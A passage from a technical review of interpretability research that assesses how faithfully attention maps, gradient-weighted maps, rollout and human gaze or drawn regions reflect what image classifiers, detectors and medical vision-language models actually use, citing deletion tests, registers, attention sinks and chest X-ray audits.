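| Collar | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 1.0 | +0.6 |
| Ear | 0.2 | 3.0 | +0.6 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| Grass | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1.0** | | **0.4** | | **0.3** |

In one example, a network classifies an image as "fox". Its attention map highlights the collar three times as strongly as the ear, although the collar lowered the fox score and the ear contributed most to it. The map would be the same for the label "dog", for which the collar is the main evidence. It also gives the ear and the grass equal importance, because it shows only the attention weights, not the content they multiply.

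Hiding one patch at a time by attention masking shows the error. Without the collar, the weights on the ear and the grass grow to 0.5 each, and the fox score rises from 0.4 to 1.75. Without the ear, the weights become 0.75 for the collar and 0.25 for the grass, and the score falls from 0.4 to −0.25.

The example also shows why gradients help. The gradient of the fox score with respect to each attention weight is w · v, so multiplying the weight by its gradient gives the patch's exact contribution. After negative values are set to zero, as is usual, the map shows 0 for the collar, 0.6 for the ear and 0.1 for the grass. In a real network with many layers, the product is only an approximation, because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes.

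### Background tokens and registers

Attention maps from large vision transformers often have bright specks on empty sky or plain walls. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues traced these specks to a small group of tokens whose norm was roughly ten times that of the others. A token's norm measures the overall size of the numbers that represent it. These tokens made up about 2% of the total in the model they examined most closely.

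The high-norm tokens tended to appear where a patch looked much like its neighbours. Compared with ordinary tokens, they held less information about their own patch, such as its position and pixel values, but more about the image as a whole, such as its class. The researchers concluded that the network reuses redundant patches to store information about the whole image.

A bright speck on the sky in an attention map may correctly show that the classification token takes important information from the token at that position. But that information came from elsewhere in the image, so a viewer will wrongly conclude that the network used the sky.

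The researchers fixed this by adding a few extra learned tokens, called registers, that do not correspond to any patch. The network can store image-wide information in the registers, which are not used in its final output. Networks trained with registers had much cleaner attention maps. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), Jiang, Dravid and colleagues avoided the retraining. They found that a small set of neurons produces the high norms, and they moved these neurons' large values to an extra, untrained token in existing trained networks.

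A cleaner attention map is not necessarily more faithful. If the classification token takes its image-wide information from registers, a map drawn only over the patches omits that information. Lappe and Giese reported in 2025 that large models with registers produced clean attention maps that did not accurately reflect how the models combined information from different parts of the image, because their image-wide output came mainly from the registers.

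### Does the top region support the answer?

In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) use a simple test of whether the sign of an explanation weight matches the region's effect on the answer. They hide the word or image region whose weight has the largest absolute value. The model's confidence should fall if the weight was positive, or rise if it was negative, which is possible only with some explanation methods. They count a change in the opposite direction as a violation.

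They tested nine explanation methods on text tasks and on questions about images, averaging the results over three ways of hiding a region. To find out why gradients help, they also multiplied attention weights by only the size of the gradient or only its sign. These are the shares of cases with a violation:

| Explanation | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
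| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |

In 40% of the questions about images, hiding the region with the most attention made the model more confident in its answer. Hiding a region with no consistent effect should do so about half the time, so raw attention did only a little better than chance.

The last two rows separate the two faults in the fox example. Multiplying by the size of the gradient still gives only positive weights, so the drop in violations from 40% to 25% must come from choosing a different region. Multiplying by the sign keeps the same top region and changes only whether it counts for or against the answer, which reduced violations to 27%.

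Raw attention often scored well on other measures of faithfulness in the same study, because those measures average over many regions, and averaging can obscure a mistake about the top one. The test is a fair criticism of presenting an attention map as the evidence for an answer, but it matters less if the map is only meant to show where information came from. Liu and colleagues did not test plain image classifiers.

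### Adding layers and gradients

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, tested image classifiers using a score called SaCo. They ranked an image's pixels by a saliency map and divided them into ten equal groups. They replaced one group at a time with the image's average colour, restoring it before replacing the next, and recorded how much the model's confidence fell.

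SaCo compares every pair of groups. It adds the difference in saliency to a total if the group with the higher saliency had at least as large an effect as the other, and subtracts it otherwise. Dividing the total by the sum of the absolute differences gives a score between −1 and 1.

Suppose three groups have saliencies of 6, 3 and 1, and replacing them lowers the confidence by 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20. The first group has the highest saliency and causes the largest drop, so its saliency differences from the other two, 3 and 5, add to the score. The second group has a higher saliency than the third but causes a smaller drop, so their difference of 2 is subtracted. The score is (3 + 5 − 2) / (3 + 5 + 2) = 0.6. A random map should score about 0.

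Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over three vision transformers on ImageNet photographs:

| Map | SaCo |
|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.18 |
| Attention combined across layers | 0.25 |
| Last-layer attention with gradients | 0.38 |
| Attention combined across layers, with gradients | 0.46 |

Last-layer attention did worse than the other attention-based methods but beat a random map, Grad-CAM (0.11) and integrated gradients (0.16). Combining layers improved the results both with and without gradients. The improvement is easy to interpret in the comparison without gradients, because neither map contains information about the class.

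Gradients helped more, but the comparison is less fair because Wu and colleagues measured confidence in the predicted class, which favours maps made for that class, as the breast MRI comparison showed. The scores also depend on the number of groups. Last-layer attention scored 0.32 with five groups instead of ten, and 0.14 with 20.

### Expert boxes on medical images

*Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) compared last-layer attention with Grad-CAM and with the relevance method that Chefer and colleagues introduced in 2020. It used four datasets of medical images, showing colon polyps, breast tumours, inflammation of the oesophagus, and abnormalities in bone X-rays. Medical experts drew boxes around the disease in 50 images from each dataset.

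The researchers trained the same transformer design on each dataset from four starting points, which gave 16 models. One starting point used random weights, and another used weights from a model already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The other two used weights learned from ImageNet without labels, one with DINO and one by filling in missing patches.

In the pointing game, attention beat Grad-CAM for 14 of the 16 models. It beat the relevance method for ten models, tied for two and lost for four. But when the researchers drew a box around the top 5% of each map and measured its overlap with the expert's box, the relevance method won for 13 models. They recommend attention maps for finding the single most important point and the relevance method for most other purposes.

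All these scores measure plausibility, and two of the results show that they are weak evidence of faithfulness. For inflammation of the oesophagus, the model that started from random weights was right only 69% of the time, but its attention map peaked inside the expert's box in 98% of the images. The other three models were right about 85% of the time, but their maps peaked inside the box less often. The boxes in this dataset were often large, so they were easy to hit.

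For polyps, the model first trained to classify photographs was right 99.7% of the time, but its attention peaked inside the expert's box in only 36% of the images. The model may have recognised polyps by something outside the boxes, or the attention map may not have shown what the model used. The experiment cannot distinguish these cases because Chung and colleagues did not hide any part of the images. They warn that comparisons with expert annotations can mislead when a model relies on spurious correlations.

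### Wafer maps and product photographs

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* measured faithfulness directly. Its main dataset consists of wafer maps, small images that show which chips on a disc of silicon are defective. A classifier sorts them into eight patterns of defects, such as a ring or a scratch, and a ninth class for wafers without a pattern. The audit used a small vision transformer with patches 4 pixels wide and computed deletion scores on 198 maps, replacing pixels with zero:

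| Ranking for the same transformer | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| RISE | 0.093 |
| Attention rollout | 0.221 |
| Random | 0.480 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 |

Rollout did far better than chance here, so the attention weights contained information about what the classifier used. Using all the layers also mattered. Averaged over three trained copies of the network, rollout scored 0.211 and last-layer attention scored 0.367. RISE did much better than either method.

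Grad-CAM's chance-level score is harder to interpret. The audit applied Grad-CAM to the transformer's last layer, after which only the classification token affects the class scores. Gradients taken there would be zero for every patch, so the map would be empty. This could explain the score, and the audit shows a blank Grad-CAM map for one wafer. Grad-CAM can work for a vision transformer, since it was among the best methods for the transformer on the breast MRI scans.

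The audit also applied Grad-CAM to three other networks: ResNet18 and DenseNet121, which are convolutional, and Swin, a transformer that builds feature maps as a convolutional network does. The convolutional networks' Grad-CAM maps were no better than a random ranking and showed nearly the same blob for very different wafers. Rollout kept its lead on the 140 wafer maps that all four networks classified correctly. This check matters because the small transformer was less accurate than the other networks, and a weaker classifier might rely on fewer pixels and so be easier to explain.

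Rollout lost its lead when the audit blurred pixels instead of setting them to zero. Its deletion score rose to 0.693, and ResNet18's Grad-CAM came first with 0.559. On a wafer map, zero is the value of the area outside the disc, so zero filling removes a defect completely. Blurring a compact cluster of defective chips can leave enough of it for the classifier to recognise. Zero is therefore the more natural choice for these images, but the ranking depends on that choice.

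The second dataset, MVTec AD, contains photographs of 15 categories of products and materials, and the classifiers had to detect defects. On 200 photographs with defects, rollout came last among the four pairs of network and method:

| Network and method | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| ResNet18 with Grad-CAM | 0.413 |
| Swin with Grad-CAM | 0.509 |
| DenseNet121 with Grad-CAM | 0.671 |
| Small vision transformer with rollout | 0.770 |

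The comparison behind this reversal involves different networks as well as different methods. A network that stays confident when much of the image is missing gets a high deletion score with any map, so part of the difference may not be due to rollout. Within the small transformer, the methods ranked in the same order as on the wafer maps, with RISE at 0.656, rollout at 0.770 and last-layer attention at 0.857. The audit's photograph results come from only one trained copy of each network, and these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, unlike the wafer classifiers.

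Rollout also had the highest overlap with the real defects in these photographs (0.244, against 0.141 or less for Grad-CAM on the other networks). An engineer who judged the maps by how well they marked the defects would therefore have chosen rollout, which had the worst deletion score.

### Filtering the weights

Ayyar and colleagues argue that attention is useful once the noise is removed. They tested their filtering method, RFEM, and its gradient-weighted version, RFEM-Class, on photographs of Mexican buildings, which a transformer had to sort by architectural style, and on everyday scenes from SALICON. These are the deletion scores:

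| Method | Buildings | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.345 | 0.324 |
| RFEM | 0.323 | 0.323 |
| RFEM-Class | 0.282 | 0.321 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.414 | 0.324 |

Neither RFEM nor rollout uses information about the class, so comparing them isolates the effect of filtering the heads separately. The gain on buildings was 0.022, which is small next to the standard deviation of about 0.17 across images. Gradients gave a larger gain but also added information about the class. On everyday scenes, the four methods were nearly tied. AttnLRP, which passes relevance backwards through every part of the transformer, did slightly better there (0.312).

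Another test compared the effect of removing the most important areas of an image first with that of removing the least important first. A larger difference gave a higher score. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, a random map scored 0.02, and a blob in the centre of every image scored 1.26. RFEM scored 8.05 and RFEM-Class 8.33. Attention maps that only reflected the tendency of objects to be near the centre would have scored about the same as the blob.

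Filtering is also cheap. RFEM took 0.012 seconds per image, about the same as rollout, and RFEM-Class took 0.030. AttnLRP took 0.09.

### When the defence holds

These results rule out the strongest criticism, that attention weights reveal nothing about what an image classifier uses. They support the narrower claim that an attention map is a fast, approximate guide to where the network took its information from. To find out what counted towards a class such as "malignant" or "fox", the weights need to be combined with gradients for that class, because on their own they cannot separate evidence for the class from evidence against it.

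Rollout suits a transformer in which a classification token gathers information from all the patches, but not Swin, which has no classification token and restricts attention to small windows. In a large transformer, it is also worth checking how much attention goes to registers or high-norm background tokens, since a patch map will omit or misplace the information they hold.

Even with a suitable network, a good result on one kind of image is weak evidence of a good result on another, so the map still needs a removal test on the network and images in question.

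In *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) add stability as a condition for faithfulness. They found that slight changes to an image can move a transformer's attention to the wrong region. Under their definition, a faithful transformer keeps most of its top-ranked patches and nearly the same prediction for every change to the image up to a set size. To achieve this, they add random noise to the image, then remove it with a diffusion model (a network trained to clean up noisy images) before the transformer processes the image.

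If a map changes while the network's output and the evidence behind it stay the same, that is a good reason to distrust the map. But a stable map can still be wrong, since a map that never changed would be perfectly stable. In the wafer audit, DenseNet121's Grad-CAM maps ranked the pixels no better than chance, yet they were more stable on average than the transformer's rollout maps under slight rotation, shifting or added noise (0.891 against 0.845, where 1 means no change).

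## Do attention maps explain the answers of vision-language models?

Unlike an image classifier, a vision-language model receives a question along with the image, and it can sometimes answer from the question alone. Software can still draw a heatmap when the image had no effect on the answer, because some image tokens always get more attention than others. Researchers therefore have to check that the model used the image before they ask whether the map marks the right part of it.

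### Answering without the image

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, the questions from six benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. Guessing accounts for some of this. On questions with four options, guessing is right 25% of the time, so a model that scores 50% with images would keep half its accuracy by guessing.

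The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the public questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, which luck cannot explain.

The problem is smaller on some benchmarks. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a set of questions about CT and MRI scans, reports text-only accuracy close to chance. But *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 correctly answered 46.9% of questions about microscope images of tissue without seeing the images, and Gemini-3-Pro 53.5%, both far above chance.

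*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) measures this for a single model using text-only agreement, the share of questions on which the answer stays the same when a blank grey image replaces the real one. Agreement was 66.4% for MedGemma-4B and 85.0% for the larger MedGemma-27B. These figures need careful interpretation, because a model that reads the real films perfectly can still have high agreement. If 80% of films lack the finding in question and the model answers "no" to every blank image, its agreement will be 80%.

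Swapping in another patient's X-ray is a better test. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and replaced each X-ray with one for which the correct answer was the opposite. A model that read the X-rays perfectly would change every answer. Gemma-4-26B, MedGemma-1.5-4B and Qwen3-VL-32B changed about half of theirs. LLaVA-Med-7B changed none, because it answered "yes" to every question whatever the image. An attention map for LLaVA-Med-7B could highlight a diseased lung without explaining why the model answered "yes".

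### The chest X-ray audit

In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan tested whether heatmaps for vision-language models mark what the answers depend on. They mainly studied MedGemma-4B, in its original form and in two versions fine-tuned to answer consistently when the wording of a question changes. Fine-tuning changed only layers 15 to 19 in one version and all 34 layers in the other. They also tested two chest X-ray models, LLaVA-RAD and CheXagent, and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B. Two convolutional classifiers trained on chest X-rays, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, served as positive controls, because their Grad-CAM maps should pass the tests if the tests are sound.

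There were three tests:

- **Boxes:** They compared the most-attended 10% of image tokens with boxes that radiologists had drawn on 637 films from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They repeated this with boxes they had shifted, or placed or sized at random.
- **Masks:** They measured how much of each map's mass fell inside radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of finding, using 643 examples from a dataset called CheXlocalize. They also played the pointing game.
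- **Causal maps:** They made a causal map of the model's preference for its answer, greying out the patches of a 16 by 16 grid, and correlated it with the attention map.

On the first test, the original MedGemma's attention covered the true boxes slightly less (0.037) than the shifted boxes (0.042) or the two kinds of random box (0.052 and 0.048). The fine-tuned versions did no better, and neither did other layers.

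On the second test, no method placed more than 22% of its map's mass inside the radiologists' outlines for any vision-language model. Grad-CAM's share was similarly low, at 20.9%, for one of the control classifiers. Even a good map can have a low share, because a coarse map of a small finding spills over the edge of the outline.

The gain over shuffled maps is more informative, but it doesn't cleanly separate the two groups either. In the pointing game, the same classifier beat shuffled maps by 12.5 percentage points, while gradient-weighted attention from a fine-tuned MedGemma beat them by 17.1. Attention rollout for MedGemma hit the outline in only 0.3% of cases, and Qwen3-VL's attention never hit it.

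The third test is the only one of the three that measures faithfulness. These are the results on PadChest:

| Model | Correlation of attention with causal map | Share of attention in radiologist's box | Share of causal map in box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma, layers 15–19 tuned | −0.050 | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| MedGemma, all layers tuned | −0.168 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
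| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

The rank correlation between MedGemma's attention heatmap and the causal map is −0.098, which is reliably below zero but tiny. The two rankings share about 1% of their variation (the square of the correlation), so the heatmap gives almost no information about which patches matter. The negative sign does not mean that MedGemma's answers depend on the patches the heatmap leaves dark. The radiologist's box held 14.8% of the causal map but only 8.7% of the attention, so it mattered more to MedGemma's answers than the attention suggested.

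LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation in the table, but it also used the image least. Its text-only agreement was 99.1%, and *PSF-Med* lists its PadChest answers as heavily biased towards "yes". A rank correlation ignores the size of the effects, so if hiding three patches shifts one model's preference by 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001 and another's by 3, 2 and 1, both get the same score. LLaVA-RAD's attention may well track the image's small influence, but that influence rarely changes the answer.

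Sadanandan and Behzadan found that 0.5% of the causal map lay inside the box, and they also treat this as a sign that LLaVA-RAD barely used the image. This is weaker evidence, because a small share could mean that other parts of the film mattered more.

### Limits of the causal maps

The audit lists no causal-map correlation for either control classifier, so it is unclear what a good map would score on the most important test. Grad-CAM scored 0.254 on an image classifier, which suggests that a good map's score might not be high.

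The missing control matters because other, very different methods also disagreed with the causal map, so the map itself may be partly wrong. The researchers compared six methods with the size of each patch's effect, regardless of whether hiding the patch weakened or strengthened the answer. All six scored below 0.06 for every version of MedGemma. Integrated gradients scored −0.276 for the original version, about the same as attention (−0.263).

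One possible reason is the size of the patches, each of which covers 1/256 of the film. An enlarged heart covers many patches, and hiding one leaves the heart looking just as large, so the causal map can miss the evidence entirely. A tiny lesion is smaller than a patch, so hiding it also hides healthy tissue. Qwen3-VL's grid was even coarser, at 8 by 8, to save memory.

The choice of fill seems to matter less. The main results use mid-grey, but the researchers found no positive correlation with any fill they tried.

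The correlation was positive on a different set of chest X-rays. On 300 questions from VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection, the correlations for the three versions of MedGemma were +0.061, +0.061 and +0.053. These results rule out a general claim that attention points away from the evidence, but they support the more modest claim that attention was a poor guide on both datasets.

The audit also included insertion and deletion scores. DenseNet121's insertion score was a statistically significant 0.024 better than a random ranking's. The vision-language models' scores all differed from random by 0.024 or less, so this test is little help in judging how far apart the two groups are.

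### Answers that depend on the radiologist's box

CheXagent doesn't expose attention weights between text and image, so Sadanandan and Behzadan tested its answers by hiding the radiologist's box and comparing the effect with that of hiding a random region of the same size. On PadChest, hiding the box reduced the model's preference for the answer by 0.038 more than hiding a random region did, but the confidence interval included zero. On VinDr-CXR, the difference was 0.568 with grey filling and 0.692 with blurring, so the grey rectangle alone can't explain the effect.

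The researchers' explanation is that CheXagent depends on the marked region when the boxes match the annotation style it learned. They did not separate the effect of annotation style from that of other differences between the datasets. The result still shows that a medical vision-language model can use the right region, at least on some X-rays, so a bad heatmap does not prove that the model failed to use the diseased region.

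Lotfinia and colleagues ran a similar test on 452 questions about findings that were present. They blacked out the radiologist's box, or a region of the same size elsewhere, usually the mirror image on the other side of the chest. These are the shares of correct answers that changed:

| Model | Radiologist's box hidden | Matched region hidden |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% |
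| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Image-only classifier | 6.3% | 2.8% |

For three of the vision-language models, the box mattered more than the matched region, though only slightly for Qwen3-VL-32B. A model can rely heavily on an image and still keep most of its correct answers when the marked region is hidden, as the image-only classifier did. This classifier receives no question, so it can't answer from text, and it changed 59.5% of its correct answers when the researchers swapped in a film with the opposite label. Hiding the box changed only 6.3%, perhaps because the film contains other signs of disease. In some cases, the radiologists had also drawn a second box, which stayed visible.

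### Image tokens that absorb attention

One fairly well understood cause of misleading attention maps is that a model can give high attention to image tokens that have little effect on its performance. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *See What You Are Told* that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave high attention to the same few image tokens, mostly in the background, whether it was processing the word "knife" or "cup". Performance hardly changed when they stopped the text from taking information from these tokens, but it fell significantly when they blocked the same number of random image tokens.

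These tokens are attention sinks, which language models also have in text, often at the first token. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, found that an image token becomes a sink because its key vector points in the same direction as the text sink's, so queries that match the text sink also match the image token. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four such tokens per image received 66% of the attention on the image in the layer where they were strongest.

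The researchers removed this resemblance by editing the sinks' keys without changing the rest of each token. In four models, attention returned to the text sink and accuracy changed by at most three points, but the attention maps changed far more. Before the edit, the most-attended image token was never on the object the question was about, while afterwards it was in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model.

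Sinks have so little effect because their value vectors are small. In the layers where sinks were strongest, they received 29–77% of the attention on the image but contributed only 3–16% of the attention output.

However, deleting every bright background token from a map would be a mistake. Gemma-4's sinks have values of ordinary size, and removing them changed its output. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes sinks that arise in the language model from those that come from the vision encoder, like the high-norm background tokens in vision transformers. The encoder's sinks carry a rough summary of the whole image. They helped with questions about the overall scene, but removing them helped with questions about details.

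Researchers disagree about how much the language model attends to the encoder's sinks. Luo and colleagues found that the sinks received about seven times as much attention as ordinary image tokens, whereas *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the language model largely ignores them.

The attention of whole heads can be a misleading guide in the same way. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) reports that blocking image attention in the 100 heads that attended most to the image caused a net loss of about zero (−0.002) in the probability of the correct answer, after subtracting the loss with a mismatched image. The net loss was 0.125 for a set of heads chosen by a search for visual heads.

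Sinks could explain some of the chest X-ray results. Qwen3-VL's attention never peaked inside a radiologist's outline. In Zhang and colleagues' photographs, it also never peaked on the target until they removed the sinks, after which it did so in 47% of images. But sinks probably can't explain the low correlations with the causal maps. Even if four of MedGemma's 256 image tokens were sinks and had the least effect on the answer, they would lower a rank correlation by only about 0.05. Removing them might bring the correlation of −0.098 closer to zero, but the attention map would still contain almost no information about the answer.

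### A map that passed a masking test

The best result for attention comes from Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026), in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*. Their model, built on Qwen3-VL-8B, writes down something it needs to check in the image. A separate component, the visual grounder, uses this text to attend to the image and returns 32 vectors, which the model inserts into its reasoning before it continues.

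The researchers hid the image regions that the grounder attended to most, and compared this with hiding the same number of random regions. They used V* Bench, a set of questions about fine details in photographs:

| Image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 83.8% |
| Random regions hidden | 77.7% |
| Most-attended regions hidden | 36.5% |

Hiding the attended regions lowered the score by 47.3 points, while hiding random regions lowered it by 6.1. The answers therefore depended on the regions the map marked, a very different result from that of the chest X-ray audit.

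Part of the difference may come from the grounder. The audit averaged attention over many layers and heads, most of which may do something other than find evidence, whereas Zhu and colleagues' map comes from the grounder alone, a small module trained to find evidence. During the last stage of training, the model received a reward for each correct answer, and a further reward if the grounder's attention also resembled a map from SigLIP, a separate model that matches images with text.

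This training may not be essential. On the same benchmark, Zhang and colleagues used the same base model's ordinary attention to choose which part of each photograph to enlarge. The chosen part missed the target 78% of the time with the sinks in place and 10% of the time after they were removed.

The task probably also matters a great deal. A V* question usually concerns a small object in a large photograph, and the answer is visible only in that part of the image. Any map that highlights the object will pass the masking test, even a box from an object detector unrelated to the model. Disease on an X-ray, by contrast, can spread over both lungs or leave several signs, and the answer may be guessable from the wording of the question.

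The tests also differ. Zhu and colleagues hid many regions at once, which can remove a whole object, while the audit hid one patch at a time and scored the ranking of all 256 patches. A map can pick out the top few regions correctly and still be useless for ranking the rest. The random control on V* is lenient because random regions often miss a small object. Hiding the regions marked by a shifted copy of the map would be a stricter control, though it seems unlikely to close a gap of 41 points.

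Masking had a smaller effect on two older models. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) hid the 30% of patches that received the most attention, and accuracy fell by 8.2 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 for PaliGemma. Hiding a random 30% would probably lower accuracy too, so only part of the drop may be due to which patches were hidden. They also found that tidy attention maps did not indicate correct answers. Across 3,090 questions, the correlation between correctness and the number of separate bright areas in the map was 0.001.

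A useful next experiment would be to repeat the V* masking test with the base model's own attention, after removing the sinks, and then run the same test on X-rays. If masking reduced accuracy on V* nearly as much as it did with the grounder, but reduced it little on X-rays, the task would explain more of the difference than the trained component.

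## Can a region marked by people be faithful to a model?

A deletion or insertion test needs only a model and a ranking of image areas, so researchers can score a human importance map even if the people who made it knew nothing about the model. Some human maps have done well on these tests, and a few have scored higher than heatmaps computed from the model itself.

### Scoring a human map as a saliency map

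The researcher first uses the human data to rank the pixels. For eye tracking, this usually means placing a small blur at each point where a participant's eyes paused and adding up the blurs from all participants. For drawings, it means counting how many people's outlines contain each pixel. The rest of the test is the same as for a Grad-CAM map.

A good faithfulness score shows that the places people chose also affect the model's output. People may have chosen those places for reasons unrelated to how the model uses them. For example, if a network recognises lighthouses by the lantern, and people looked at the lantern because it was bright, their gaze map will be faithful to the network by coincidence.

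Human maps also have gaps that saliency maps don't. Müller and colleagues had gaze data from 25 people who deliberately looked at the relevant parts of photographs of lighthouses and windmills, but the gaze covered as much as 10% of the image in only 5 of the 20 photographs. The order of the remaining pixels is arbitrary, so the later part of a deletion curve means little. People also mark evidence only for the correct label. If a network calls a lighthouse a windmill, Grad-CAM can produce a map for "windmill", but there is no human map for that label.

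### Gaze maps on classifiers and detectors

Liu and colleagues recorded people as they searched street scenes for vehicles, and also tested gaze maps on two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and Xception. For the classifiers, they used 144 ImageNet photographs from 18 classes, such as zebra, harp and umbrella. ResNet-50 classified 91% of the photographs correctly and Xception 89%. Each photograph had two gaze maps, one from people who named the object aloud as quickly as they could and one from people who typed an explanation of the label as if for a young child.

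The researchers filled deleted areas with random colours and inserted areas into a black image, 1% at a time. Their deletion score measures how far the model's score fell, so higher is better, the reverse of the usual convention.

For the classifiers, both kinds of gaze map were less faithful than Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++. Gaze recorded during explanation was more faithful than gaze during classification. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who only have to name an object look at just enough of it to do so, while people who explain a label look at as much relevant evidence as they can. Typing an explanation also takes longer than saying a word, and longer viewing alone could make the map cover more of the object.

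The results were different for object detectors. Liu and colleagues trained two of them, Yolo-v5s and Faster R-CNN, on driving scenes. Yolo-v5s finds objects in a single pass, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then labels them. They recorded 49 people searching for vehicles in one set of 160 scenes, and 27 people searching in another.

Ordinary Grad-CAM works poorly for detectors because it averages the gradients over each feature map, which discards information about where a particular car is. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested FullGrad-CAM, which multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell and adds up the maps for all detected objects. They also tested a version of FullGrad-CAM that keeps only positive gradients.

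The gaze maps scored better than the gradient-based maps in most insertion comparisons. They also scored better on deletion for Yolo-v5s, but both versions of FullGrad-CAM beat them on deletion for Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN pools each region into 7 by 7 cells, which gave its heatmaps a grid pattern. Liu and colleagues discount its deletion result because, they argue, such fragmented areas distort deletion scores. They may be right, but the same grid could have lowered the heatmaps' insertion scores and made gaze look better on insertion.

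Liu and colleagues conclude that people and detectors may use similar information, which existing attribution methods fail to capture. A simpler explanation is that a detector's score for a car depends heavily on the pixels where the car is, and people searching for cars look at cars. Plain boxes around the vehicles might score just as well, so they would be a useful control. A classifier, by contrast, can use anything in the photograph that helps predict the label.

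Some of gaze's lead may also come from blurring rather than from where people looked. The researchers blurred the gaze data, whereas the raw heatmaps for Yolo-v5s consisted of small, scattered spots. In their second study, adding a blur fitted to gaze data raised the insertion score of a gradient-based map for Yolo-v5s from 0.010 to 0.081.

The researchers also tested whether the FullGrad-CAM maps that most resembled gaze were the most faithful ones. These are the correlations across images:

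| Detector | Similarity to gaze and insertion score | Similarity to gaze and deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Yolo-v5s | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.09 | −0.04 |

The two insertion correlations are statistically significant, but even the larger one accounts for only about 3% of the variation between images. The two deletion correlations are indistinguishable from zero. So even for detectors, where gaze did best, a heatmap's resemblance to gaze barely predicts whether it is faithful for a given image.

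### Showing a network 5% of a photograph

Müller and colleagues ran a more direct test. They blacked out all but the top-ranked 5% of each of their 60 photographs of objects, indoor scenes and landscapes, then gave the images to the ResNet-152 whose decisions the Grad-CAM and XRAI maps explained. The human regions came from the drawing and gaze-pointing rounds of their earlier experiment.

The network chose among 365 categories. The table shows its top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct category was among its five most likely:

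| Region shown | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing | 0.80 | 0 | 0.15 |
| XRAI | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaze | 0.35 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 |

For objects, the network did better with the regions people drew than with those from XRAI or Grad-CAM, even though people had marked only what they themselves considered relevant. Müller and colleagues had expected the network to do best with the regions computed from it. One reason for the result may be that Grad-CAM tended to mark the lower part of lighthouses and windmills, whose most distinctive part is the top.

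Each figure covers only 20 photographs. On objects, gaze and Grad-CAM differ by one photograph (7 against 6), while drawings beat XRAI by six (16 against 10). Top-5 accuracy is also a generous measure. The network gave the correct object category an average probability of only 0.24 with the drawn regions, 0.16 with XRAI's, and about 0.05 with either gaze or Grad-CAM.

The regions people drew may have had an unfair advantage, because a region that follows the edge of a lighthouse leaves a lighthouse-shaped hole in the black mask, and the network could recognise that shape. Filling the hole with plain grey would test this. If the network still predicted "lighthouse", part of the score would come from the outline rather than the pixels inside it.

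### Why indoor scenes scored zero

An office and a dining room both contain tables and chairs, and people tell them apart partly by how the objects are arranged. A region covering 5% of the image may show little more than part of a table. The network also had to choose among many other kinds of room.

The black mask makes the task even harder because it covers 95% of the image. In the experiments by Jain, Salman and colleagues, a similar network's predictions were largely unrelated to the visible part of a photograph once a quarter of it was black.

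When Müller and colleagues showed more of the indoor scenes, accuracy rose for all the regions, though for the gaze regions it rose only at first. XRAI did best once the regions covered more than about 25% of the image, and its top-5 accuracy reached 0.9 at sizes above 30%. We can therefore learn little from the zeros at 5% about which region was the most faithful, because that size was too small for any of them to pass.

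For objects, showing more of the image lowered accuracy with both drawings and XRAI. Müller and colleagues take this as a sign that areas outside the object tended to hurt the network's performance. However, only 12 of the 20 photographs had drawn outlines covering at least 10% of the image, so the results for larger drawn regions came from fewer photographs. XRAI doesn't have this problem because its maps rank every pixel.

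### Scattered gaze and focused gaze

In the earlier comparison of protocols, gaze-pointed and drawn regions overlapped by 0.60 on objects, but the network's accuracy was 0.35 with the gaze-pointed regions and 0.80 with the drawn ones. People could classify both kinds of region about equally well.

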